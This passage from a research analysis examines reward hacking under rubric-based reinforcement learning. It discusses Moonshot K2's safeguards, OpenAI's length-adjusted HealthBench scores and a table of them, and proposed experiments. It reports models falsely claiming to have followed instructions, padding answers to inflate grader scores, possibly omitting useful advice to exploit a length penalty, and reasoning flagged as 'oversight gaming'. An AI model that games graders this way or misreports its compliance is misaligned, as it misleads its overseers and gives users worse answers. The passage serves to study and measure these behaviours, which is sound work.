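Several of Moonshot's other precautions address faults that researchers later measured in smaller models. An extra check looks for responses that falsely claim to have followed their instructions, which is the self-certification that He and colleagues saw. Another judge flags factual claims that the context doesn't support. Moonshot also sets a token limit for each type of task, and cuts off and penalises responses that exceed it.

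The report describes false claims of compliance only as something models might do, though it is reasonable to infer that Moonshot ran into gaming in its own training. It credits the self-judging method with improvements in areas including creative writing and complex reasoning, but doesn't compare K2 with a version trained without that method. K2 is therefore evidence that a developer used rubric rewards at this scale and took gaming seriously, but it doesn't show how well the precautions worked.

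Other developers disclose less. Shan and Shao report that DeepSeek-V4 used rubric-guided data and a model as judge for tasks that are hard to check, and that GLM-5's developers defined criteria such as expressiveness and long-dialogue consistency for chat and role-play. They say such practices are often only partially documented.

OpenAI has said that it used rule-based rewards for safety behaviour in 2024, but its recent documents are vaguer about its training methods. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for reasoning but does not mention rubrics. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) says that "physician-led evaluation" helped shape GPT-5.5 Instant. This could mean that OpenAI used physicians' rubrics to compute rewards, or only that it used physicians' assessments to find weaknesses and choose between versions.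 OpenAI plausibly trains on health rubrics, but this is an inference.

In the change log of its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it added examples of the model's reasoning flagged as "oversight gaming", but it does not connect them to rubrics. OpenAI also reports there that it corrected the model's HealthBench scores in September 2026 because the evaluation was misconfigured. Such errors mean that small differences between published scores may not reflect differences between the models.

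### Length penalties in HealthBench scores

OpenAI is more specific about evaluation. The GPT-5.5 card acknowledges that long answers can inflate HealthBench scores, so OpenAI began to report scores adjusted for length:

adjusted score = raw score − k (L − 2,000) / 500

Here L is the average answer length in characters, and k is the number of points that 500 extra characters add to the score. OpenAI estimated k by running several of its models at different verbosity settings. The value of k is 2.99 for HealthBench, 3.92 for the Hard subset, 0.20 for Consensus and 1.47 for HealthBench Professional, a benchmark for clinicians' uses published the same month. Answers shorter than 2,000 characters get a bonus.

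An extra 500 characters raises the score about 15 times as much on the full HealthBench rubrics as on the much shorter consensus rubrics. This fits the finding that padding raises coverage without making answers more appropriate. But part of the difference arises because OpenAI's models already score about 95 on Consensus, which leaves little room for longer answers to score higher. OpenAI also acknowledges that some of the extra text on the full benchmark is useful to readers.

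| Model | Raw HealthBench score | Average length (characters) | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 2,904 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 4,222 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.7 | 2,645 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.7 | 2,275 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 |

GPT-5.1 has the highest raw score and the lowest adjusted one. Its answers were 1,318 characters longer than GPT-5's. By OpenAI's estimate, the extra length should have added 7.9 points, but the raw score rose by only 1.1. Later models wrote much shorter answers. According to LLMReference's *HealthBench*, which tracks published scores, a preview of GPT-5.6 averaged 1,764 characters and had a raw score of 55.6, or 57.0 after adjustment. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.6, the raw score fell by 7.5 points while the adjusted score barely changed, so someone who looked only at the raw scores would conclude that the models had become worse at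 health questions.

On HealthBench Professional, the adjusted score rose from 46.2 for GPT-5 to 51.8 for GPT-5.5, while average length grew by only about 200 characters, so length can explain little of the improvement.

None of these models pads its answers as heavily as the small policies did. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the weighted-sum policy's medical answers were nearly three times as long as GPT-5.1's. Either OpenAI doesn't train on rewards of that kind or it controls length in some other way, and the published scores don't show which.

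Training on the adjusted score could also create a new loophole. On HealthBench, deleting text raises the adjusted score if the raw score drops by less than about 3 points per 500 characters deleted, even if the text was useful. A policy might then learn to leave out advice that carries few points.

### What disclosure would settle the question

A released model has gone through several kinds of training, so its benchmark scores can't isolate the effect of rubric rewards. A developer could measure that effect by having experts, working without a rubric, compare the model from just before rubric training with the one from just after. The developer would also have to disclose which model did the judging, how it combined the verdicts, and what other safeguards it used. Otherwise readers couldn't tell whether a good result came from the model's size or from a safeguard such as Moonshot's token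 limits.

Separating the effect of the policy from that of the judge would take at least four runs, pairing a small and a large policy with both a weak and a strong judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* already includes three of these runs for medicine, two with the 7-billion-parameter policy and each judge, and one with the 32-billion-parameter policy and the weak judge. Training the larger policy took about four days on 32 Nvidia H100 chips, roughly five times the computing time of the smaller one. Outside researchers with that much computing power could run the larger policy with the strong judge without waiting for a company to publish its own results.
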